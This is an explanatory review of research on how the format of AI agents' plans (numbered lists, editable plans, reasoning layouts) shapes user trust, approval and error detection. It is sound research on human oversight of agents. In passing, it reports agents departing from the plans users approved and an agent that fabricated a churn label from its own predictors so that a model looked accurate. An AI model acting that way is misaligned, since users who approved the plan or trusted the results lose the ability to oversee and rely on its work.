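# How presentation format affects user trust in AI agents' unverified plans

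## Unverified plans, trust and how trust is measured

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing files or making bookings. Many agents show the user a plan before they act, usually a list of proposed steps. Others show only the result, with some account of the steps behind it. In both cases the user often faces an unverified plan, which is a proposed course of action, or a result based on one, that neither a person nor a reliable test has checked for correctness.

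An agent can present the same plan as numbered steps, a flowchart, a chart on a dashboard, or a polished document with tick marks beside the finished items. The format may well affect whether the user believes the plan, approves it or notices its errors, even though it does not affect whether the plan is right. Researchers in human-computer interaction study these effects. They matter most when the agent will spend money or delete files, because the user's approval may be the last check before an action that is hard to undo.

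### Where users meet a plan

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", approve it but review each edit, or keep the agent planning and tell it what to change. The user can also press a keyboard shortcut to open the plan in a text editor and edit it directly.

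A user who approves a plan and then lets the agent work in auto mode may never look at a single edit, because a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode is usually the starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, so users who want a plan to approve generally have to switch on plan mode.

Anthropic publishes a sample plan for engineers that describes how to build a web page where customers can look up the status of a claim. The plan names three files, divides the work into three steps, and lists the evidence required to show that the page works: a test covering the four states a claim can be in, and a screenshot that matches the approved design. It also lists as a risk that another system accepts at most 50 requests a second, so the page must store answers instead of requesting them each time. An engineer cannot tell from the plan's statement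 alone whether the true limit is 50 or 500.

Cursor, another coding tool, changed its name to Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept its agent harness, the software through which the model reads files and runs commands (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The documentation under the old name, Cursor's *Plan Mode*, describes a routine much like Claude Code's. The agent asks clarifying questions, researches the code and writes a plan, which the user edits through chat or directly in the file before clicking to build. Smith's *Introducing Plan Mode* describes the plan as a text file with file paths, code references and a to-do list that the user can add to or trim. If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor advises undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again.

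Agents also present plans for tasks outside programming. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. If the request is unclear, the system first asks a question. It then shows a plan in an editor as a sequence of plain-language instructions, which the user can change directly or by sending a message. Nothing runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". A progress bar then counts the completed steps.

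An agent may work for minutes or hours, so a misunderstanding in its plan is easier to fix before it starts than after it finishes. The user may also know something the agent does not. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's own site, they can fix the plan with one edit. A plan written as a computer program could express far more than one in plain language, but fewer people could read it. Mozannar and colleagues also expect that a user who has seen the plan can watch the agent less closely while it works. This saves effort if the user has read the plan well, but a user who missed an error will be paying less attention when the agent acts on it.

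Researchers call this way of working plan-then-execute: the agent writes a full plan, then carries it out step by step. Once the work is under way, the user can also read the agent's trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) define a trace as the information an agent's interface gives about its progress, which can include the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, references and screenshots. They say a good trace lets users find errors accurately and without needless effort. A finished result with a trace can still be an unverified plan in the sense given above, because a record of the steps is not evidence that they were right.

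### Trust, reliance, preference and finding errors

Suppose an agent proposes a five-step plan to book an employee a shuttle to work, and step 2 names the wrong pick-up point. Studies often fail to distinguish four questions about the employee: whether she believes the plan is right, whether she approves it, whether she likes the way the tool displays it, and whether she notices the wrong pick-up point.

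Trust is a user's belief that a plan is right, while reliance is what the user does with the plan, such as approving, using or changing it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) makes the same distinction, treating trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as behavior, and warns against inferring either one from the other. People who say they trust a system may still fall back on their own judgment, for instance because they will have to answer for the outcome. Conversely, an employee in a hurry may approve a plan she has doubts about.

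How a user responds to a chatbot's answer may not show what she thinks of it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sort what users write after an answer into accepting, checking and challenging. A user who simply moves on counts as accepting, whatever she privately thinks. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the question goes back to the same system that made the claim and may settle nothing. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot, measures stated intentions instead. Its questionnaire records "intended reliance", meaning how willing people say they are to rely on the system next time, not whether they have approved anything.

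Preference is a judgment of the display, not the plan. An employee may like a flowchart because it is tidy and quick to read. Error finding measures performance, and scoring it requires someone who knows where the flaw is.

The same display could make a user like a plan and trust it more while making its errors harder to find. Suppose the shuttle plan shrinks each step to a short label in a colored box. The user may prefer this version because it takes less effort to read, and she may trust it more because it looks orderly. But if the label for step 2 says only "Choose pick-up point", the wrong address is no longer on the screen, and she cannot find the error by reading. With a long list of every detail, she might dislike the display and feel less sure of the plan, but catch the mistake. She might also give up at step 1 and approve the plan anyway. Experiments are needed to find out which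 of these happens, and asking users only "Do you trust this plan?" would not show whether they liked the display or caught the error.

The goal is therefore calibrated trust, which means trusting sound plans and distrusting flawed ones, rather than high trust in itself. Over-trust is believing in a plan more than its quality warrants. Over-reliance is acting on a plan or result that is wrong or unsuitable. The employee who approves the shuttle plan while half expecting trouble over-relies without over-trusting. To measure calibration, researchers need an independent judgment of each plan's quality to compare with the user's answer. For example, He and colleagues count trust as calibrated when a user trusts a plan with the top expert rating or distrusts a plan with any lower rating.

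A false alarm is a report of an error in something that is correct. If false alarms aren't counted, a person who reports an error in every plan gets a perfect score for detecting errors. Error localization is identifying the step that contains the error, as when an employee says "step 2 has the wrong address." An employee who can say only that "something is off" has detected the error but doesn't know which step to repair, and may change a correct one.

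### Counting good and bad approvals

The approval rate is the simplest measure of reliance, but by itself it gives almost no information about whether people approve the right plans. For example, users might see 100 plans, 60 sound and 40 flawed, in either display A or display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved (of 60) | 54 | 36 |
| Flawed plans approved (of 40) | 6 | 24 |
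| Approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flawed plans approved | 15% | 60% |
| Share of sound plans rejected | 10% | 40% |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 88 | 52 |

Users approve 60% of plans with either display, but they approve 15% of the flawed plans with display A and 60% with display B. Users of display B approve sound and flawed plans at the same rate, as they would if they chose at random, so their approval does not indicate whether a plan is sound. They make 52 right decisions, fewer than the 60 they would make by approving every plan unread.

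Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this contrast in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They separate how often a person follows an AI's recommendation when the two disagree from how well the person tells good recommendations from bad ones. A person can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall ("reliance loss"), or by following it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss"). Their framework assumes that people have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Someone approving a plan often lacks one, but the distinction still applies. A perfect reader of these 100 plans would approve 60, the same number approved under both displays, so all the loss is discrimination loss, with 12 wrong decisions under A and 48 under B.

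Researchers disagree about what counts as "over-reliance". The usual definition applies to each decision separately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. By this definition, display A produces 6 cases of over-reliance and display B produces 24. Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition confuses a bad policy with bad luck. If an AI is right far more often than its user, and the user cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, the user's best policy is to follow it every time, even though some answers will be wrong. They therefore define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, and by that definition neither display produces any over-reliance.

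Their objection is sound as a point about blame, because a user who approves a flawed plan may have judged as well as anyone could. But the case-by-case count is still more useful for comparing displays. The employee with the wrong pick-up point misses her shuttle whatever the average approval rate was, and the purpose of the comparison is to find out whether the display gave her a fair chance to see the error.

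Some experiments ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's, which allows finer measures of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where they start out right and the AI is wrong. Someone who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 0.75 and 0.4, which means they follow bad advice nearly as readily as good advice.

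If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that a trip will cost 400 euros, the agent's plan estimates 600, and the user settles on 550. The weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.75, meaning the user moved three quarters of the way toward the agent's estimate. A value of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that the user adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if the user's first guess equals the agent's estimate. Weight of advice measures only reliance. If the trip actually costs 420 euros, relying on the plan increased the user's error from 20 euros to 130.

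Studies that compare displays often report Hedges' g, the difference between the averages of two groups or conditions, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. A g of 0.5 for time spent, for example, means the average times are half a standard deviation apart.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. With two separate groups of twelve people, a g of 0.2 has an interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.0, so the display could help, do harm or make no difference.

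### What a claim about format has to show

To support a claim that format changes how well people judge plans, a study should present the same plans in different formats and include both correct and flawed ones.

A study needs both sound and flawed plans to compare displays fairly. If every plan is sound, the display that leads people to approve everything will score best. A study with only flawed plans will instead favor the display that makes people suspicious of everything, because there are no sound plans for them to reject wrongly. The researchers must also know which plans are flawed, and where. This is fairly easy when the flaw is a wrong date, but harder when the plan is merely unsuitable for the person who asked.

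Keeping the content the same is the harder requirement. Turning a list of ten steps into a flowchart with five boxes also removes half the text. If users then miss a wrong date that was in the removed half, the cause may be the missing text rather than the flowchart format. A fair comparison would cut the list to the same five steps or put all ten in the flowchart.

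## Why people approve flawed step-by-step plans

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people saw six plans from an AI agent, three sound and three flawed, and said whether they trusted each one. Participants who could not change the plans trusted the flawed ones just as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time. This mostly reflects widespread over-trust, but the scoring rule also counts some reasonable answers as mistakes and some poor ones as good judgment, so each task needs to be examined separately.

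### The plan-then-execute experiment

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and handled six everyday requests in a simulation, so no real money moved. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

All six plans were numbered hierarchies up to three levels deep. In the currency plan, main step 2 was "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with "Buy euros" under it as 2.1 and the details of the purchase as 2.1.1 to 2.1.3. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a main step contained two jobs, the agent would do only one of them.

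The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and the others had to take the plan as the agent wrote it. Within each half, some people approved or corrected the agent's actions one at a time, while the rest only received the result.

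Every participant answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, reserving 5 for plans that covered every requirement and gave every necessary detail. Trust counted as calibrated if a person said yes to a plan rated 5 or no to a plan rated lower.

Someone who says yes to all six original plans scores 50% under this rule. The averages in the four groups were 50% or 51%.

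The table gives the results by task. The last two columns cover only the group that could neither edit nor supervise. Since the plans stayed fixed in that group, the share of people who trusted each plan follows from the calibration score.

| Task | Starting plan | Calibrated trust in the plan (range over four groups) | Trusted the plan (fully automatic group) | Correct outcome (fully automatic group) |
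|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency trades | Flawed | 11–27% | 89% | 0% |
| 2. Credit card repayment | Flawed | 11–21% | 79% | 78% |
| 3. Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Weekday alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 94% | 95% |
| 5. Return flight | Correct | 82–90% | 87% | 98% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 81% | 6% |

Calibrated trust was 3–27% where the starting plan was flawed and 75–97% where it was correct. A simple explanation is that people approved nearly every plan, which was right only when the plan was correct. The gap does not necessarily mean that they judged correct plans better than flawed ones.

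Trust in a plan had almost no relation to its quality. Across all participants and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and *calibrated* trust, and take it as a sign that users calibrate better when the plan is good. But if every participant had said yes to all six original plans without reading them, this correlation would have been even higher, at about 0.95.

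Trust correlated more strongly with how risky a task felt (−0.29) than with how good the plan was. People who had used language models more tended to trust the assistant more, but they were no better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

### How much of the trust was misplaced

Task 1 is the clearest case. The user wanted two currency trades, but the plan put both under one main step, so the agent made only the first. Among the people who could not edit this plan, 80–89% trusted it, although it never succeeded.

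This is strong evidence of a particular kind of over-trust. The plan appears to cover both trades with the right amounts. The tutorial explained the plan format, but even a careful reader would have missed the flaw if they had forgotten that each main step means one action.

Task 2 is much less convincing. The user gave only the last five digits of a credit card, and the plan lacked a step for finding the full number. He and colleagues write that the agent therefore cannot carry out the whole task correctly, but their results show a correct outcome in 78% of the fully automatic runs, a discrepancy they do not explain. In that group, 79% of participants trusted the plan to work. That share nearly matches the success rate, yet the scoring rule counts all of them as miscalibrated.

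In task 6, a trip to Japan, participants were asked about the outcome of carrying out the plan, but their answers were scored against the quality of its text. The plan was correct as written, so the 81% of the fully automatic group who trusted it got full marks, even though it produced a correct outcome only 6% of the time. One step was to ask the user to choose among several itineraries, but in automatic runs the agent chose one itself, usually one that did not fit the request.

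Task 3, booking a television repair, falls in between. The plan's last step matched none of the agent's available actions, and in the run He and colleagues print, the agent sent the same repair request twice. In the fully automatic group, 90% trusted the plan, which worked 44% of the time.

Participants also trusted the plans too much when the plans are judged by outcomes instead of expert ratings. Averaged over the six tasks, 87% of the fully automatic group trusted the plan, but 54% of the runs succeeded. Trust also did not match success across tasks. Participants trusted the currency plan, which always failed, slightly more than the flight plan, which nearly always worked.

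Seeing the result helped only partly. In the fully automatic group, 11% distrusted the currency plan before it ran, and 48% distrusted the execution afterwards. The other 52% trusted it even though it had left out one of the two trades they had asked for.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three sound plans were for less risky ones. This probably makes the main finding stronger. People who sensed risk tended to trust less, so the riskier tasks should, if anything, have made participants warier of the flawed plans.

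The study included only three flawed plans, each with a different kind of flaw. Participants were paid a few pence to handle someone else's errands, and people might read more carefully if their own savings were at stake. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a stronger agent would probably not make these particular mistakes.

For the question of format, the main limit is that the format never changed. He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. Some comments fit this explanation. One participant liked how organized the plan was and thought the numbered steps left "less room for errors or misinformation". But nobody saw the same plans as a paragraph or a diagram. The study shows how readily people trust a plausible plan, and it cannot say how much of that trust the numbering produced. (Experiments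 that compare step formats come in the next section.)

### Letting users edit the plan

If people approve flawed plans because they read them passively, letting them edit the plans might help. Gaole He and colleagues expected it to, because they saw editing a plan as similar to debugging a program, which should make the reader more critical. Mozannar and colleagues likewise hoped that having the user and the agent work on the plan together in Magentic-UI would make success more likely.

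Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But the trust of participants who could edit was no better calibrated than that of participants who could not, and on the alarm task it was significantly worse calibrated.

Editing also made correct plans worse. The three correct plans started at 5 out of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. The television repair plan, already flawed, also got worse.

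Only the currency plan improved, from a quality of 2.0 to about 2.35. Its success rate rose from zero to 10–13%, so most editors still failed to complete both trades. Fixing the plan required splitting one step in two. Over the whole study, participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times.

Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who edited felt less confident about the plan, but this lower confidence was not specific to flawed plans. One participant found the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

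Supervising the execution worked somewhat better. On the trip to Japan, where the mistake appeared only when the agent picked an itinerary, supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. That rate is still low, but people could at least see that the itinerary did not match the request.

In an office setting with a newer model, people hardly used the plan editor. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with a plan mode and one without it. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked clarifying questions, then showed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Only 10 participants changed the first plan in any way, and 2 edited it directly. Yet 14 praised being able to edit it, and most preferred the plan mode on nearly every question about their experience. The finished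 spreadsheets were similar in both modes.

This should not be called over-trust, because Kumar and colleagues planted no errors in the plans, and users are right to leave a good plan alone. The plans may have needed few changes because participants had already told the agent what they wanted when they answered its questions. They answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 37% of their new requirements came up in those answers, compared with 7% after they had seen the plan. Asking questions therefore seems to draw out what users want better than showing them a plan and waiting for objections. The study did not test whether asking questions also helps people notice errors.

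Better editing tools can raise users' trust in a plan, but higher trust doesn't prove that users are catching its flaws. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a structured, editable plan for coding agents, with marked decisions, acceptance checklists and comments on individual parts. Participants rated their confidence in its planning workflow at 4.43, against 3.64 for the comparison workflow. They also reported being more ready to authorize the plan and better able to judge its assumptions. The researchers note that these ratings capture stated readiness, not decisions in participants' own projects. A tool could earn such ratings by helping people find errors or merely by feeling thorough.

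In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people revised plans for a group of cooperating agents. The researchers saw many of them inspect intermediate results early on, then hurry through the second half of the session and accept output that looked plausible. Average trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the rise is hard to interpret because the first figure measures trust in language models generally and the second measures trust in this system.

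### Asking the agent to refine its plan

Users often ask the agent to try again instead of editing a plan themselves. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of a comparison between a language model and a classical planner, a program that searches possible sequences of actions for a plan.

Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners:

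- a classical planner, whose plans were always correct;
- GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, whose plans were correct half the time;
- GPT-4o with an explanation of whether the plan worked and, if not, why;
- GPT-4o with refinement, where the participant picked one of two highlighted lines and the model rewrote the plan from there.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after receiving this extra information, and they also accepted or rejected every plan. With the classical planner and plain GPT-4o, the extra information was only a verdict on whether the plan was correct.

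Here people did distinguish between good and bad planners. Their average trust before the verdict was 5.68 for the classical planner and 3.97 for plain GPT-4o, though part of this gap may exist because participants knew the verdict on the first plan when they rated the second. With plain GPT-4o, they made an average of 1.52 correct decisions out of 2, compared with the 1 they would have made by accepting every plan.

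That is much better than the participants did in He and colleagues' experiment, where they did no better than if they had trusted every plan. What was on the screen may explain the difference. In the robot task, a reader who knows where each ball starts and where it should end can trace the steps and find the mistake. Readers of the currency plan had nothing comparable to trace. But the two studies also differ in many other ways, including the people, the models and the length of the plans, so this is only a plausible explanation.

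Average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 after the model refined its plan, while trust in plain GPT-4o fell from 3.97 to 3.85 after the verdict. Correct decisions fell to 1.38 out of 2 with refinement. Neither difference from plain GPT-4o was statistically significant, so refinement may raise trust, but it did not improve people's judgment. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants assumed a revised plan had been corrected, although the same model wrote both versions.

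The design also allows a simpler explanation. After seeing a plain GPT-4o plan, participants learned whether it was right, and half the time it was wrong. After a refinement, they saw only the new plan. Trust may have held up better after refinements because participants weren't told when those plans were wrong.

Explanations produced the study's only clear gain, significantly raising the number of right decisions from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2. This result also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and each one stated whether the plan was correct. An agent explaining its own unverified plan would not have that answer to give. Surprisingly, 12% of the decisions were still wrong, even though participants read the explanation before deciding.

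### Evidence from stronger agents

The 2026 studies use newer models, but none of them repeats He and colleagues' design. The nearest is by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant ones. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error. (Most participants also answered questions about the plan first, a remedy that belongs with the designs that require effort.)

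In the raw figures, people were less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, as in He and colleagues' experiment. The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between individuals, gives the opposite result. It also reverses the ranking of the experimental groups, although the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. Swapping right and wrong answers when scoring one of the analyses would produce this pattern. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the study offers only weak support for the earlier finding.

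*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which errors people miss. In two exercises without AI, 20 professionals at a large technology company improved a flawed plan and criticized a flawed notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. More than half caught most of the errors stated outright in the text. For example, 70% objected when an analysis of who adopts a tool left out people who had not adopted it.

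Almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against its evidence. All 20 participants missed one where the notebook reported correlations near zero, such as −0.005, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

The same participants also spent 30 minutes building a model to predict which employees would leave a company, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions included a note that the data did not record who had left. The agent tended to make up this information from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the model looked very accurate, but its predictions were meaningless. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, though four of them were experts. One participant said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading.

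People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better. The sample is small and comes from one company, and the half-hour limit surely discouraged checking. Still, the pattern fits the older experiment. The newer model still made plausible errors, and the ones users missed were those that careful reading alone does not reveal.

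Even if a user catches every error in a plan, the agent can still go wrong when carrying it out. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the plans with the top rating led to a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Later agents also stray from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined a common set-up in which the agent writes a plan and then alternates between reasoning and acting. Across three benchmarks, only 22–45% of runs kept the structure the agent had declared, and runs with longer plans kept it less often. Software built to enforce a particular structure closed much of the gap between plan and execution. A departure from the plan may be harmless, or even an improvement, but a user who approved the plan and stopped watching could not tell.

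## How step structure and length affect error checking

Researchers have varied how an AI's reasoning is divided into steps and how much of it people see. Most used arithmetic, logic puzzles or exam questions, where it is easy to tell which answer or step is wrong.

### One problem in three layouts

Suppose 14 colleagues need taxis to a conference and back. Each taxi seats four passengers and costs 30 euros each way. An AI works out the total but rounds 3.5 taxis down to 3, so it arrives at 180 euros instead of 240. In plain step-by-step reasoning, its solution might look like this:

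1. Each taxi seats 4, and 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, so the group needs 3 taxis.
2. Three taxis at 30 euros each cost 90 euros one way.
3. The return journey costs the same, so the total is 180 euros.

Another layout puts a plan before the solution:

- Plan: find the number of taxis, work out the cost one way, then double it.
- Solution: 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, so 3 taxis. 3 × 30 = 90. 2 × 90 = 180 euros.

The AI can also split the problem into smaller ones and carry each answer forward:

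1. How many taxis does the group need? 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, so 3.
2. What do they cost one way? (We already know: the group needs 3 taxis.) 3 × 30 = 90 euros.
3. What do they cost both ways? (We already know: one way costs 90 euros.) 2 × 90 = 180 euros.

The plain version encourages the reader to check each line against the one before it, while the plan encourages a check of the overall approach. If the AI had forgotten the return journey, the plan would make that easy to see. Here the plan is fine, though, and a reader who has just agreed with it may skim the arithmetic. The subproblems give the reader three small questions to check separately, but the line "We already know: the group needs 3 taxis" repeats the mistake as if it were settled. All of this is guesswork about how people read, so the experiments are needed to test it.

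### The six-format experiment

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared these three layouts with three others: a direct answer, a solution based on a reusable template, and several separately generated solutions with a majority vote. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the solutions in all six formats. The researchers started with 140 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and kept the 27 that the model answered correctly in every format. For nine of these problems, they planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and checked each one by hand.

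The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each worked through three problems and saw each problem in all six formats in random order. Only one problem tested error finding, so each person looked for errors in that problem six times, sometimes with an error present and sometimes without. After a few rounds they probably knew the right answer. The random order keeps this repetition from favoring any one format, but the repetition should have made errors easier to find than in a plan that someone reads once.

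| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Noticed an error in a flawed solution | Localization (of answers naming a step) | Stated reliance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% (2/26) | 22/24 | 95.5% (21/22) | 4.04 |
| Plan, then solution ("plan-and-solve") | 26% | 19.2% (5/26) | 23/24 | 57.1% (12/21) | 3.88 |
| Chain of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% (5/24) | 24/26 | 90.5% (19/21) | 3.52 |
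| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% (4/23) | 26/27 | 52.2% (12/23) | 3.54 |
| Several solutions with a vote | 0% | 12.5% (13/104) | 43/46 | 73.2% (30/41) | 3.37 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% (3/24) | 25/26 | 60.0% (15/25) | 3.32 |

The remaining 10% of participants saw no difference or weren't sure which format they preferred.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but verify better with plain ones. The evidence for the preference is thin, since plan-and-solve got 13 votes as the most helpful format overall and plain reasoning got 11. Plain reasoning got 16 votes as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect, and plan-and-solve got 6. But 16 people said plan-and-solve made them feel most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning, compared with 4 for plain reasoning. Participants seem to have had a fair idea of which format helped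 them catch mistakes, and at least some of them valued something else more.

The false-alarm gap is even weaker evidence, because it rests on 2 of 26 answers against 5 of 26. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favor of plan-and-solve to 31 points in favor of plain reasoning. The count also includes people who answered "I cannot determine" about a correct solution, which is closer to doubt than to a false report. False alarms are also a sign of too much suspicion rather than over-trust, though they waste the user's time and may lead the user to reject a good step.

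People noticed that something was wrong in 23 of 24 flawed plan-and-solve solutions and 22 of 24 flawed plain ones. But they found the faulty step less often with plan-and-solve, in 12 of 24 flawed solutions compared with 21 of 24 in the plain format. These counts are out of all flawed solutions, including those where people noticed nothing or couldn't name a step. The gap is 38 points, with a rough interval of 11 to 58, so it's probably not due to chance.

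It is much less clear that the layout caused the gap. The planted errors in these two formats came from only six problems, so each format had just six flawed solutions. If the plan-and-solve errors happened to be harder to identify, the format would look bad for reasons unrelated to planning. This may have happened, since none of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-and-solve solution classified the error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain reasoning. Perhaps the errors in that format were ambiguous, or a mistake appeared in both the plan and its execution.

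Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions varied in wording, detail and length as well as structure, because GPT-5 wrote each version in response to a different prompt. Comparing a ten-step list with a five-box flowchart raises the same problem.

The subproblem format doesn't fit a simple rule against structure. When people named a step as the error, they were right 90.5% of the time, almost as often as with plain reasoning. Across all flawed solutions in the subproblem format, they correctly identified the step with the error in 19 of 26 (73%). But some of those 26 came from factual questions, where the researchers planted no errors in plain solutions, so this evidence can't show which format is better.

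People also said they would rely most on plain reasoning. Its lead over plan-and-solve was 0.16 on a five-point scale, which is tiny compared with the ratings' standard deviations of more than 1. The solutions in this part of the study were all correct, so high ratings were reasonable and can't show whether people over-trusted the solutions. The preference for plain reasoning does count against the idea that the more structured formats persuaded people by their appearance.

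The structure barely helped participants see how a solution worked. They identified a point where the reasoning changed approach in 60% of plan-and-solve solutions and 58% of plain-reasoning solutions. They agreed poorly about which step mattered most in every format, and agreement was worse with subproblems than with plain reasoning.

### The same steps in a different layout

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding the content fixed. A model tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution to a school arithmetic problem, and the researchers then put the tagged content into templates. They analyzed results from 125 students, who each saw ten solutions in one of four layouts: ordinary text, text shown one step at a time, a form of computer code, or a graph (discussed in the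 next section).

Students found the faulty step 79.3% of the time when they saw one step at a time, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. They also averaged about five seconds less per problem with the step-by-step version, although that difference was not statistically significant. That version also had colored variables, a summary of the problem and a side panel that kept the question in view, so some of the benefit may have come from those features.

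The study's other accuracy measure, whether students correctly called a solution right or wrong, is hard to use because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Localization doesn't have this flaw, because a student can't find the wrong step just by assuming there is one. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, localization and response time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The comparisons between layouts have their own statistics, but the localization result for the step-at-a-time version only just passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045).

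Plain reasoning did best in one study and worst in the other, but the two studies presented it differently. Lim and colleagues displayed every format as separate steps that a participant could select, while the students in the other study read the plain version as consecutive paragraphs. Readers may benefit from clearly separated steps and gain little, or even lose something, when a plan is added. This would explain both results, but it is a guess, because no experiment has varied the two features independently.

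*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a small study of business users, comes closest to testing how people check an agent's work. Participants without programming skills judged an AI's data analyses. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but had tried only one price. When the response set out the AI's steps in a clear format, 8 of 9 participants noticed, compared with 5 of 10 who saw an unformatted response in a preliminary study. This was the only flaw for which the formatting made a substantial difference, and it was fairly obvious. When the same format also listed alternative methods, only 4 of 9 noticed. The extra material may have distracted people; if not, the drop shows how unstable results from such small groups are.

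Formatting also led participants to describe the analyses more completely, often mirroring the AI's outline. They may have understood the method better or just had an outline to repeat.

None of these experiments compared the same text with and without numbers, headings or bullets. The effect of numbering alone therefore remains unmeasured, even though numbering is the most common way to display a plan.

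### Longer answers and visible reasoning

The best-known evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 179 people read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it explained. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in all.

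Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than none. The evidence for the first difference is strong, since the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none (a Bayes factor of 25). But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

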